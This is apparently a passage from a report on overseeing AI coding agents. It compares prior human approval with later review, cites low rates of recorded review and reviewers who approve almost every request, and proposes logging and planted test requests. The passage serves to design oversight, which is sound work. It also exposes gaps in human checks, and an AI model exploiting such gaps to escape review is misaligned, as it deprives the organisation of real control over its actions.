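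Steps that nobody approves beforehand still need review later, and that review often leaves no record. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of coding agents' proposed changes had no record of human review, though some people may have looked without leaving a comment. Amazon introduced extra reviews by senior engineers after outages that internal documents linked partly to AI-assisted changes, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. This is compatible with Brandwine's view, because examining a finished change is a different job from approving every command.

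None of these studies gave reviewers the same number of hours under both arrangements and compared the harm that got through. On present evidence, the bank should have people approve the plan and the irreversible actions and review a sample of finished work, with an automated check handling the other actions.

AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* suggests recording what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened. An organisation can then move a type of action from prior approval to later review if the results stay good, and back if they don't. Agreement between the person and the agent is poor evidence for dropping prior approval, because people who approve 97% of requests will agree with almost any agent. The organisation should check how the actions turned out and plant a few dangerous requests before it stops requiring approval.
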